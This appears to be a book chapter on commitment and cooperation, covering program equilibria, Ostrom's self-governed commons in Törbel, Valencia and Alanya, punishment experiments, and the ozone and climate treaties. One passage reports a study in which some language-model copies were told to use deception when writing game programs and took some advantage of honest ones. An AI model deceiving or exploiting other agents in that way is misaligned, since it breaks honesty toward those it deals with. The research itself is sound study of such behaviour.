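Programs that read each other can sustain many outcomes besides mutual giving. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) covers any *commitment device*, such as a program, contract or agent, that chooses a player's action based on which device the other player has chosen. The paper proves that in any two-player game with finitely many actions, suitable devices can sustain the same range of payoffs in a single round as the folk theorems establish for patient players in a repeated game. Players may also choose an action without committing, and the other player's device can't observe that action.

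In the giving game, terms are stable only if each player gets at least the 1 it can guarantee itself. Suppose both programs specify that Bill always gives and Rose gives 40% of the time, and that both keep if the texts differ. Rose then gets 3.6 on average and Bill gets 1.2. This is a bad deal for Bill, but he would get at most 1 by changing his program. Terms under which each gives half the time are also stable, though each then gets only 2 on average.

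Two programs that always keep are also in equilibrium. If Bill's program always keeps, regardless of what it reads, Rose gains nothing by submitting a cleverer one. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate only with each other. A flexible lawyer is never a worse choice than a tough one, and is better if the other spouse's lawyer is flexible. But if both spouses have tough lawyers, neither gains by switching alone. Duclaux and colleagues prove that mutual keeping remains an equilibrium however much the programs can see of each other, so reading code can help avoid the bad outcome but doesn't rule it out.

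The bad outcome is easier to escape than in Kavka's society, where avengers did worse than uncompromisers if avengers made up less than a tenth of the population. FairBot loses nothing by meeting a program that always keeps. If a fraction f of the players use FairBot and the rest always keep, FairBot's users get 1 + 2f on average and the others get 1, so FairBot's users do better even when there are only a few of them. Simulators with p = 0.1 do better than programs that always keep once simulators make up more than 1/18 of the population.

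### Experiments with populations and language models

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations that could use any of eight programs, including a version of FairBot and programs that always gave or always kept. If both players gave, each got 2, and if both kept, each got nothing. If only one gave, the giver lost 1 and the keeper got 3. The researchers used AI language models to write most of the proofs of how each program would treat the others, and checked the proofs with separate software. The equilibria fell into three groups, in which the players got 2, 1.5 or 0 each.

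In the simulations, programs that earned more than average became more common. With eight programs and randomly chosen starting shares, every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual keeping was still an equilibrium. With a different set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations ended in full cooperation. In most of the eight-program populations, FairBot survived alongside unconditional givers, which could leave the population open to exploitation, as compromisers could in Kavka's society.

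The researchers also varied how much the programs knew about each other by giving each one only probabilities for which program it faced. Better information generally led to more cooperation, with a few exceptions when the programs knew very little. If each player can always swap a program for one that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, the only outcomes that are stable without randomising are those already stable in the original game.

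Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. They first tested whether twelve models could read such code. They gave each model 239 human-written strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked it to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

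Copies of another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other. One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the programs moved around a grid collecting coins, and a player lost 2 points whenever the other player took a coin of its colour. Each pair of models played ten matches, and between matches they could read each other's latest program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, and some to use deception where it helped.

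The deceptive models took some advantage of the honest ones but did not do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to predict which types would spread in a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest models was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones. In the coin game, the models that simply maximised their payoff took over.

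It's hard to tell how much reading each other's code contributed to these results. The programs analysed each other's code most in the first match, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the models soon settled on simple variants of Tit for Tat, which respond to past moves. The models may also have learned such strategies from their training data. The experiment shows that language models can write and revise programs of this kind, but it is a weaker test of Tennenholtz's idea, which doesn't require repeated play.

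### Does a commitment use up agency?

Submitting a program doesn't change what Rose wants, and she can decline to submit one. But if she submits one, she can't change her mind after Bill's program has read it. If she could still switch to keeping at the last moment, Bill would have no reason to trust her code. Like Prude when he signs a contract, she uses her agency to limit what she can do later.

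How much she loses by this depends on how well she has foreseen the circumstances. If moths ate Bill's cap this morning, her program will still trade for it unless she included an exception. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* describes program games from the point of view of the people who design the programs. On this view, a program is like a set of written instructions, and only its author's agency matters. But if the program were an agent with aims of its own, someone else would have chosen its commitments.

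Rose's right to decline is also worth only what she would get by declining. In the giving game that is 1, the same as before anyone had programs. But if Bill could also burn down her house, his program could threaten to do so unless she always gave. The theorem would then allow outcomes far worse for her than if they both kept.

### Racing to commit first

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs at the same time. Kalai and colleagues credit the economist Thomas Schelling with the observation that a player can gain from a commitment, for example by sending an agent with instructions that nobody can change. Suppose Rose publishes a program that she can't alter before Bill has written his. Her program gives 40% of the time if Bill's program always gives, and otherwise it keeps. Bill's best reply is to always give, which brings him 1.2 instead of 1, while Rose gets 3.6. Bill would have done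 better by publishing the same program first.

If both players rush to commit without looking, each program demands that the other always give. Neither gives, so both keep. Suppose each player can either make this demand or adapt. A player who adapts accepts the other's demand, or shares equally if the other also adapts. The table lists Rose's payoff first.

| | Bill demands | Bill adapts |
|---|---|---|
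| **Rose demands** | 1, 1 | 3.6, 1.2 |
| **Rose adapts** | 1.2, 3.6 | 3, 3 |

Each player does best by demanding if the other adapts, and by adapting if the other demands. If they can't coordinate on who will demand, there is an equilibrium in which each demands with probability 3/4. Their demands then clash 56% of the time, and each gets only 1.65 on average. Players who escape a Prisoner's Dilemma by being able to commit can therefore still face another coordination failure.

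Bill could protect himself by committing in advance to refuse unequal terms. Rose would then get only 1 by demanding them, so she would do better to offer equal terms. Alternatively, he could commit to accepting her demand three times out of four. Demanding would then bring her 2.95 on average, slightly less than the 3 she would get from equal terms, and if she demanded anyway, he would lose less than by always refusing. Either policy works only if Rose learns of it before she commits, so they might race to announce their policies instead.

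The programs also need to agree on which terms are fair. This is easy in the giving game, where the players are in identical positions, but Barasz and colleagues leave open how programs should bargain in more complicated games. They think agreement would be harder still among three programs that had to divide a fixed prize and would lose it unless a majority accepted the same division.

### What people use instead

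People can't read each other's minds the way these programs read code. Barasz and colleagues write that human abilities bear "only the slightest analogy" to their setup. Governments and companies may be closer to it, because outsiders can sometimes read their constitutions or bylaws. But officials still have to interpret those rules, and may break them.

Kalai and colleagues give contracts as an example of a commitment that depends on the other person's commitment. Like Tennenholtz's program, a contract takes effect only if both people choose the same text, but people can talk beforehand to make sure they do. A contract can also settle, without a mediator, who gets an item that can't be divided. Rose and Bill each write 1 or 2 and seal it in an envelope. If the numbers match, Rose gets the item, and otherwise Bill does. Anyone who picks a number at random has an even chance, whatever the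 other person writes. But the loser may refuse to hand the item over, so the contract usually needs a court to enforce it.

Shops make a similar commitment when they publicly promise to match any competitor's price. A rival then can't attract customers by charging less. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller, so the shops avoid a price war but their customers pay more.

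Inspection could also help with the hidden values that stopped Rose from buying Bill's cap. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies devices that let agents reveal private information only under certain conditions, and shows when this can lead to an efficient outcome without a mediator. People can reveal some information this way, such as receipts or accounts, but Bill has no comparable way to show how much his cap is worth to him.

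## Pastures, canals and fisheries governed by their users

Neighbours who share a pasture can count each other's cows. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that people who are free to use a shared pasture will ruin it. Suppose ten herders share a pasture that is already full. One more cow would earn its owner 10 but do 15 of damage by eating grass the other cows need, and all ten herders would share that damage equally. After bearing 1.5 of the damage, the owner would still gain 8.5, while the group as a whole would lose 5. Every herder can make the same calculation, so they go on adding cows.

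Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". The phrase leaves open who does the coercing, but many readers assumed it had to be someone outside the group. By 1978 Hardin saw only two alternatives, private enterprise and socialism, and wrote that people in a crowded world must answer to a "Leviathan", Hobbes's name for the sovereign. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes one writer who thought only central government could save shared resources and another who thought only private property could. She argues that both claims are too sweeping, because some groups have governed a pasture, canal or fishery themselves for centuries.

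### What an outside authority has to know

Ostrom describes two herders who can each graze a meadow moderately or heavily. They get 10 each if both graze moderately and nothing if both graze heavily. If only one grazes heavily, he gets 11 and the other loses 1. An authority that fined heavy grazers 2 would make moderate grazing the better choice for each herder, as long as it never made a mistake.

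Suppose instead that the authority imposes the fine of 2 on a heavy grazer with probability y and wrongly imposes it on a moderate one with probability x. Grazing heavily always earns a herder 1 more but adds 2(y − x) to his expected fines, so the fines deter heavy grazing only if y − x is above 1/2. If the authority judges correctly 70% of the time, y is 0.7 and x is 0.3, a difference of only 0.4. Both herders then overgraze and pay an average of 1.4 each in fines, which leaves them worse off than if there were no authority.

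The herders see the meadow every day and know far more about it than an official does. Ostrom suggests that they could write their own contract, pay someone to enforce it and share the cost. This is worth doing if each herder's share is less than 10. But they may misjudge how much grazing the meadow can stand, or their enforcer may not do the job.

Splitting the meadow in two leaves each herder dependent on the rain that falls on one half. If rain falls on only one half this year and only the other half next year, each herder will have a year without grass. They could trade fodder or insure each other, but sharing the whole meadow already spreads the risk.

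### Cows and hay in Törbel

Törbel is a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. Its farmers own their fields, gardens and hay meadows privately but share the high summer pasture, the forest, the irrigation channels and the paths. In 1483 the villagers founded an association to regulate the pasture and forest. Under a rule written in 1517, no citizen may send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed over the winter. The village was still enforcing this rule when the anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel in the 1970s.

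The rule limits the herd without anyone having to measure the grass. It is also easy to check, because all the cows go up the mountain together and the herdsmen already count them to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese, which depends on how many cows it sent. A local official fines anyone who exceeds the limit and keeps half the fine. But the limit depends on hay being scarce. If farmers could buy cheap hay from the lowlands, the same rule might let in many more cows.

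The villagers vote on the statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to set policy and elect officials. The owners owe work on the paths, huts and corrals in proportion to the number of cattle they send to graze. A forester marks the trees that are ready to cut. Households then form teams, cut the trees, stack the logs in roughly equal piles and draw lots for them. Because no household knows which pile it will get, none gains by making one pile better.

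Netting (1976), in *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common*, finds that the villagers had held land both in common and privately for at least five centuries, and he rejects the idea that their shared pasture is a relic from before private property. He thinks common ownership suits land like high pasture, which, unlike a vegetable garden, has low and unreliable yields per hectare, is hard to improve, and is useful only in large areas that need joint investment.

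The SES Library, a database of case studies, records that Törbel's complicated schedule for irrigation water led to unequal shares, disputes and occasional theft. People settled their conflicts privately and made the schedule more flexible by trading water or buying it from the Church.

### Taking turns in Valencia and Alanya

The farmers around Valencia, on Spain's dry eastern coast, depend on canals from the river Turia. In 1435, eighty-four farmers met in a monastery to approve rules for two of the canals, and many of the customs they wrote down were already old. The right to water is attached to particular pieces of land. When water is short, as it usually is, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order. A farmer opens his gate when the water arrives and takes as much as he needs, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he must wait for the next round. In a severe drought, officials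 give priority to the crops that need water most and limit each farmer's time.

The farmers on each of seven canals elect a chief officer, the *syndic*, who must farm land on that canal himself. He employs guards and can lose his job if he allocates water unfairly. Every Thursday the syndics hold a court outside the cathedral, where they hear disputes in public and without lawyers. The syndic of the canal involved takes no part in the decision.

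In Alanya, Turkey, about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best places to set their nets. According to the SES Library, they took about 15 years to work out a solution. Each September they list the usable sites, space them so that no net blocks another, and draw lots for where each fisher starts. Each day they all move one site east until January, and one site west after that.

The daily move between sites matters as much as the lottery. Suppose one site is worth 10 a day and the other 2. If the lottery assigned sites for the whole season, the loser would get 2 every day and would be tempted to fight for the better site. If the two users swap daily, each averages 6, and today's loser needs the rule to protect his own turn tomorrow. Kaivanto (2018) finds that where sites differ greatly in yield, a lottery is not self-enforcing without some further feature such as this rotation.

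| | Törbel's pasture | Valencia's canals | Alanya's fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may use it** | Citizens, with as many cows as they can winter | Owners of irrigated land, in turn | Licensed fishers, one site a day |
| **Who watches** | An official and the herdsmen | The next farmer in line and paid guards | The fisher whose site it is that day |
| **What a breach costs** | A fine | A fine and damages | A confrontation, usually settled at the coffeehouse |
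| **Who can change the rules** | The citizens | The farmers on the canal | The fishers |

### Why anyone bothers to watch

Taylor's objection to sanctions also applies to monitoring, since everyone would rather leave it to somebody else. The turn-taking rules in Valencia and Alanya largely avoid this problem because users guard the rules without needing a reward for it. The farmer who is next in line watches the one before him because he wants his own water, and the Alanya fisher who arrives at his site at dawn will find any intruder there.

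Elsewhere, people who watch for rule-breaking often get a reward. In the fifteenth century, people who reported an offence on the canals of Castellón, near Valencia, received a third of the fine. In some Japanese villages with common forests, the guards could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught, and drank the sake themselves.

Castellón's surviving account books record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Farmers themselves brought roughly a third of the cases. Ostrom estimates that about a thousand irrigators each had roughly 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and that around 200 of the fines were for doing so. Recorded thefts therefore amount to 0.8% of those chances. Even if the guards missed three thefts in four, farmers used only about 3% of their chances to steal.

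The fines can't explain this on their own, because they came to a few pennies, while stolen water could save a season's crop. Ostrom borrows the term *quasi-voluntary compliance* from Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers to describe people who choose to obey as long as most others do. The small penalties assure them that others are not getting away with cheating. A farmer therefore has a reason to watch his neighbours, because he learns whether it is still worth following the rules. This motive is weaker than the wish to guard his own turn, though, because he could let others watch and hear the news in the village.

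Such groups also forgive more than players who follow grim trigger. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one Japanese village stole from the common forest and knew that the others did too. They took only what they desperately needed, and the inspectors kept quiet because they expected the trouble to pass. But in another village, during a severe drought, a single broken dike could have ruined many farms. All the men patrolled the dikes together every night because they didn't trust even the guards.

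### Eight principles and their tests

The rules differ so much from place to place that they can't themselves explain why these institutions last. Ostrom looked instead for what the institutions had in common, and proposed eight design principles:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is related to what they contribute.
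- Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users or answer to users.
- Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
- Users have a quick, cheap way to settle disputes.
- Outside governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
- In large systems, small groups work within larger ones.

Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that any of the principles was necessary. Her main cases can't show whether the principles help groups last, because she chose only groups that had lasted, the youngest for more than a hundred years. If 80% of lasting groups had clear boundaries, but so did 80% of the groups that collapsed, this would not be evidence that boundaries help groups last. Ostrom was aware of this problem and compared her successes with several failures later in the book.

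Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas (2009) extended the test to 112 studies in *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* The published version, *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), covers 91 studies and concludes that the evidence supports the principles well. It also splits each of three principles in two. For example, it separates knowing who may fish from knowing where the fishery ends, since a group can know one without the other.

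These reviews reduce survivorship bias but don't remove it, because researchers rarely write case studies of groups that never managed to organise. Trust could also explain some of the correlations, since people who already trust each other may find it easier both to hold meetings and to protect a forest. In 2016, Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared 69 cases and found that the importance of a principle depended on the resource. Clear membership rules mattered most for mobile resources such as fish, while monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation. In every setting, success was associated with rules that suited local conditions and kept benefits in proportion to contributions.

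### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in a village. In one that Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published in 1992, eight people shared a resource and each had 25 tokens per round. A token kept out of the resource earned 5. If the group put in X tokens, they earned 23X − X²/4 in total and divided it in proportion to what each had put in.

The group's net gain from using the resource is therefore 18X − X²/4, which peaks at 324 when the group puts in 36 tokens, or 4.5 each. But someone who expects the other seven to put in 4.5 each does best by putting in about 20, which raises his own gain from about 40 to more than 100. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone puts in 8 and the group gains only 128, or 39% of the maximum.

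| Condition | Share of maximum gain | After subtracting fines and fees |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussions | 73% | 73% |
| Fines without talking | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines the group chose | 93% | 90% |

Without talking, people did even worse than theory predicts for selfish players. A discussion more than doubled their gain, even though it changed none of the payoffs and bound nobody. Ostrom stresses in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), that this contradicts the usual prediction of game theory. Real people often keep their word, so talking can help them even though it did not help Rose and Bill in theory.

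When people could pay to fine each other but couldn't talk, they used the fines so much that they ended up with less than they would have had without them. Groups that agreed on their own fines did best and rarely had to use them, while groups that discussed fines and decided against them reached only 56%. This comparison could somewhat overstate the benefit of fines, because the groups that chose them may have been more cooperative to begin with.

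Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) tested whether people would pay to punish free riders when they had nothing to gain. In groups of four, each token contributed to a common project paid 0.4 to every member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. When the groups changed after every round, people contributed about 19% of their tokens without punishment and 58% with it. When the groups stayed together, they contributed about 38% and 85%. People punished free riders even when they would probably never meet them again, which a purely selfish person would not do. So the problem of who will punish is less severe than Taylor's objection suggests, at least when punishing costs little.

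People can also punish those who cooperate. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar experiment in sixteen cities around the world. In some cities, many participants punished people who had contributed more than they had themselves, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. When punishment was available, participants in Boston contributed 18 of their 20 tokens on average, and those in Athens contributed fewer than 6. Such punishment of contributors was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

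The participants could fine each other privately and without giving a reason. A Valencian farmer with a complaint has to take it to the Thursday court, where the accused can answer and other farmers listen. The public hearing makes it harder to punish someone out of spite, and may be why Ostrom's list includes a way to settle disputes as well as penalties.

### Who is in the group

Most of Ostrom's groups are small and stable. Le News' *The Swiss commune that inspired a Nobel prize winning theory* (2016) reports that 83% of Törbel's inhabitants were born there. Ostrom notes that none of her lasting cases involved people who differed greatly in wealth, skill or ethnicity. She adds that the users expected their grandchildren to farm the same land. That expectation corresponds to a high discount factor in the giving game.

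Size by itself may matter less. The canals of Murcia, south of Valencia, serve about 13,300 farms in some thirty irrigation communities. Each community runs its own canal, and together they elect a commission for the whole area, but a farmer deals mainly with the neighbours on his own canal. This arrangement can bring many thousands of people into one system, but it works because the water physically connects them, whereas drivers who pollute the same air don't have to wait their turn behind one another.

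These systems work partly by shutting people out, since newcomers would otherwise take whatever the members saved. Under Törbel's articles of 1483, a foreigner who bought land in the village gained no right to the pasture or forest, and the citizens kept the power to decide whom to admit. In several parts of Switzerland, poorer residents without full rights had little or no use of the common land. Some people inside the boundary also had no vote. In Alicante, another Spanish irrigation system, a farmer needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, but 63% of the farms were smaller than 1 hectare.

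A village can end overgrazing for its members partly by keeping others off the pasture, which may leave those others worse off. A landless labourer nearby might have preferred being able to use the pasture, even if it was overgrazed.

### Trawlers, wages and governments

Local rules can only control what local people do. Fishing communities on the coast of Newfoundland also allotted sites by lottery. This shared the sites fairly, but the communities had no power over the trawlers that fished for the same cod offshore, so they could not control how many fish reached the sites. The stock collapsed, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992.

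Alpine pastures are now in danger from underuse rather than overuse, because rising wages have made tending cows on a remote mountain less worthwhile. Baur, who studied the Swiss valley of Grindelwald, reports that reduced use and maintenance now threaten the common pastures. A University of Augsburg project, *Erosion of the Commons*, is examining whether Törbel still meets the conditions for successful common property. The rule of 1517 limits how many cows a farmer can send but gives him no reason to send any. Ostrom found that villages that need a unanimous vote to change their rules have adapted to higher wages more slowly than the others.

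Self-governing groups also need the state, or at least its permission. Turkish law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and Alanya's fishers deposit their list of sites with the mayor and the police each year. At a coastal lagoon, another Turkish site in the SES Library, the cooperative has exclusive legal rights to the fish and patrols the boundaries itself. A government can also withdraw what it grants. Knudsen describes how the Ottoman state formally acknowledged local ways of managing fisheries, and how the policies that supported them later ended. *State recognition of commoners' organizations is extremely important* is an interview by CDE, a research centre at the University of Bern, with researchers who reached that conclusion in a study of five Swiss cantons.

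This is a limited concession to Hobbes. The state keeps outsiders from seizing the pasture and may back up the users' decisions, but it doesn't decide how many cows each farmer sends. When it tries to, it may lack the knowledge. Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India took over forests that villagers had managed for generations. They issued detailed regulations but employed too few foresters to enforce them, and paid the foresters so little that bribes became a common source of income. Forests where villagers had once limited each other's use became open to anyone.

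### Watching that never ends

The fate of those forests suggests that the villagers had been holding off the failure. On an ordinary day a Valencian farmer has no reason to take water out of turn, because the next man in line would stop and report him. But the rules remove the bad equilibrium for that farmer only while the neighbours keep watching, the guards keep patrolling and the court keeps meeting. Ostrom thinks that reputation and shared norms were not enough by themselves, because if they had been, the users would not still have been paying for guards after five hundred years.

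This mutual watching is a form of permanent opposition, and it has lasted longer than most governments. It takes little effort when the rules let people watch one another while doing something they would do anyway, as in Alanya. It takes much more where people must turn out to work. In a group of Philippine irrigation associations, members rebuild a dam of bamboo, leaves and sand whenever the river destroys it, sometimes three or four times a year. In 1980 each working member owed an average of 39 days' unpaid labour, and about 94% turned up on any given day. The officials farm plots at the far end of the canals, so they run short of water themselves if they let farmers upstream take too much.

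The members of these groups keep their own aims. A Valencian farmer still chooses his crops and wants as much water as before, but he no longer chooses when to take it, and he gives up some privacy. A farmer in Törbel is born under a grazing limit that his ancestors accepted long before. He can speak against it at the annual meeting, though he may lose the vote. He can leave the village, but he can't take his share of the pasture with him. In the Japanese villages, the worst offenders faced ostracism or banishment, a heavy penalty for people whose fuel, fodder and roofing came from the common land.

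## Treaties on ozone and climate among sovereign states

Alanya's fishers had a government that recognised their cooperative and could have stepped in if the arrangement broke down. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, mentions them as a reason to be cautious about applying lessons from villages to states, which have no ruler above them and may decline any treaty they dislike. Ozone depletion and climate change make a good comparison because nearly the same states have tried to solve both by treaty. They have phased out the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which filters ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere, but their carbon dioxide emissions have risen for decades.

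### Why only four states sign

Suppose there are 100 identical states. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 3 to every state, including the one that makes it. Cutting therefore leaves a state 7 worse off than not cutting, whatever the others do, so without a treaty nobody cuts and everyone gets 0. If every state cut its emissions, each would get 290.

In Barrett's model, each state first decides whether to sign a treaty. The signatories then choose together what is best for them as a group, while each outsider acts in its own interest by not cutting emissions.

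| States that sign and cut | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 100 | 290 | – |

Three signatories would each lose by cutting, so they wouldn't do it. Four would each gain 2, and none would leave, because the other three would then stop cutting and the one that left would get 0. A fifth member would get 5, but it would get 12 if it left, because the other four would keep cutting. Members of any larger treaty would also gain by leaving, since a member that leaves saves 10 and loses only 3. The stable treaty therefore has four members, all of them needed, like the seven farmers who paid for a dike while three stayed at home. In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a cut divided by the benefit to one state. Here that ratio is 10/3.

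This treaty brings the world 1,160, or 4% of the 29,000 it could have had. The theory doesn't predict which four states will sign, and each of them would rather stay out.

Even though Barrett assumes that signatories always keep their word, the treaty still has only four members. International law requires states to carry out the treaties they have joined, but not to join any. He concludes that the hard part is getting states to participate. A threat strong enough to stop a member from leaving will also stop it from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider.

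Patience doesn't solve the problem either, although it was enough for Rose and Bill. They relied on grim trigger, but Barrett objects that two players who can talk would not keep punishing each other forever when both could gain by starting again. He considers a rule called Getting Even, under which a state that fails to cut must later cut for one round while the others don't. In a treaty of four states, the other three get 3 each in that round, more than the 2 they would get by forgiving the offender at once. In a treaty of 100, the other 99 would get 3 each by punishing and 290 by forgiving. All 99 would agree to forgive, and any state considering cheating can predict this.

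Larger treaties can be stable, but only when they achieve little. If a cut cost 298 instead of 10, cutting would be worthwhile only if all 100 states took part, so none could leave without ending the treaty, but each would gain only 2. The model omits differences between real states, but it explains why nearly every state might join a treaty that hardly matters and stay out of an important one.

### Punishing outsiders through trade

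States can stop trading with a polluter, even though they can't deny it the benefits of a stable climate. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against the tariffs and allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU targeted goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that both parties hoped to win in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's were due to begin. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives this as an example of a threat that worked without being carried out.

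A treaty on emissions could use this kind of threat. If 99 states have joined, the last one gets 290 by joining and 297 by staying out, so any penalty above 7 will make it join. But a trade penalty is weak when few states have joined. Suppose each member restricts its trade with outsiders, so that an outsider loses 0.2 per member. If the outsiders retaliate, each member also loses 0.2 per outsider.

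| Other states that have joined | Penalty for staying out | Net cost of joining, without retaliation | Net cost of joining, with retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 26.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 7 | 26.0 |
| 36 | 7.2 | 7 | 19.6 |
| 68 | 13.6 | 7 | 13.2 |
| 99 | 19.8 | 7 | 7 |

A state does better by joining once 36 others have, or once 68 have if outsiders can retaliate. Both universal membership and no treaty are stable, so the trade penalty has turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into something like the game of A and B. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that when outsiders can retaliate, this tipping point is always more than half of the other states, so a state that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will find it safer to stay out.

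An entry threshold can get states past the tipping point. If the treaty takes effect only when 69 states have signed, a state loses nothing by signing early, as with a pledge contract. Once the treaty takes effect, every remaining state wants to join. The threat of trade restrictions also prevents the free riding that troubled the farmers when their contract needed only nine signatures.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this on students in groups of five. In one version, a single player could commit the whole group to playing the linked game, but each player could still choose whether to contribute. In another, the group played it only if enough players voted for it to reach the tipping point, and those players had to contribute. When trade was worth a lot, 15 of the 19 groups that tried the first version coordinated very well, as did almost all of the 19 that tried the second. When trade was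 worth less, all 20 groups tried the first version but fewer than half succeeded, while three quarters of groups both tried the second and succeeded. The commitment explains much of this difference, because players who had voted for the linked game could not back out during the next five rounds.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy ozone, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. It bans members from trading these chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-members. According to Barrett, the members had never needed to impose the ban by 2008.

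The threat was believable because carrying it out would have helped the members. If they had stopped making CFCs but kept buying them, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty. The Protocol therefore limits consumption as well as production, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Negotiators also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, but experts found this was not feasible.

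Poorer countries got more time to comply and, from 1990, money to cover the cost. The money comes from a Multilateral Fund, to which rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.

*Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that twenty-four countries negotiated the treaty and that every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. Barrett and Dannenberg interpret the treaty's minimum participation requirement as an entry threshold of the kind described above. They also cite Wagner (2015), who found that, because of the trade ban, early ratifications by some countries caused others to ratify.

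The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals above Antarctica peaked around 2000. It has since fallen by about a third relative to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The hole's size is a less reliable guide because it depends heavily on the weather. Infobae's *El agujero de la capa de ozono en la Antártida* (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in two decades, yet the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. The 2026 hole covered 10.5 million square miles, and ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a scientist's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemicals at their 2000 level. This estimate probably understates the controls' effect, because without them the chemicals might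 have kept increasing after 2000.

According to the latest published full assessment, from 2022, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. NOAA, the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere, lists 31 December 2026 as the submission date for the next assessment.

### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

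Ozone was the easier problem. Its loss harms every country, mainly through skin cancer, and substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. In 1998 Barrett wrote that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* likewise points out that the benefits were large enough to support unilateral action by influential states.

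But a problem that rich countries can easily solve among themselves may still be hard to solve worldwide. Suppose each state's cut costs it 2, and is worth 3 to each of 20 rich states but only 1 to each of 80 poor ones. The rich states will make the cut regardless of what the others do, and the poor ones won't. If the rich states paid every poor state 1.50 to cut, each rich state would pay 6 and gain 240. Every rich state would still prefer the other 19 to pay, so they need an agreement on shares. The Protocol's fund sets these shares using the scale by which the United Nations divides its own costs.

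Low cost therefore explains why the rich countries acted, but not why factories didn't move abroad or why the poorer countries joined. By 2008 Barrett gave the treaty more of the credit, and wrote that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. Nobody can say exactly how much of the success was due to low cost and how much to the treaty, but the trade ban and the fund dealt with the problems that low cost didn't solve.

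The old outcome could return. In the example with retaliation, if 33 of the 100 members left together, the others would want to follow, so the trade penalty holds off the failure without ruling it out. The phase-out of CFCs may be more secure than this suggests, because few firms that have switched to cheap substitutes have a reason to switch back. That comes closer to removing the equilibrium, but it did not remove the source. Some of the substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and states had to amend the Protocol in 2016 to control them.

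### Kyoto and Paris

Barrett argues that a climate treaty must get states to join, get them to comply, and require large cuts in emissions. Any one of these is easy to achieve by giving up another. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 has almost universal membership and perfect compliance because it doesn't require any state to cut emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 called for industrialised countries to cut their emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012. The United States never ratified it. China and India did, but it set no limits on their emissions. Russia's limit was so high that the country had a large surplus of permits to sell. When the United States withdrew its support, Canada and Japan insisted on more credit for the carbon their forests absorbed, so keeping them in the treaty meant requiring smaller cuts.

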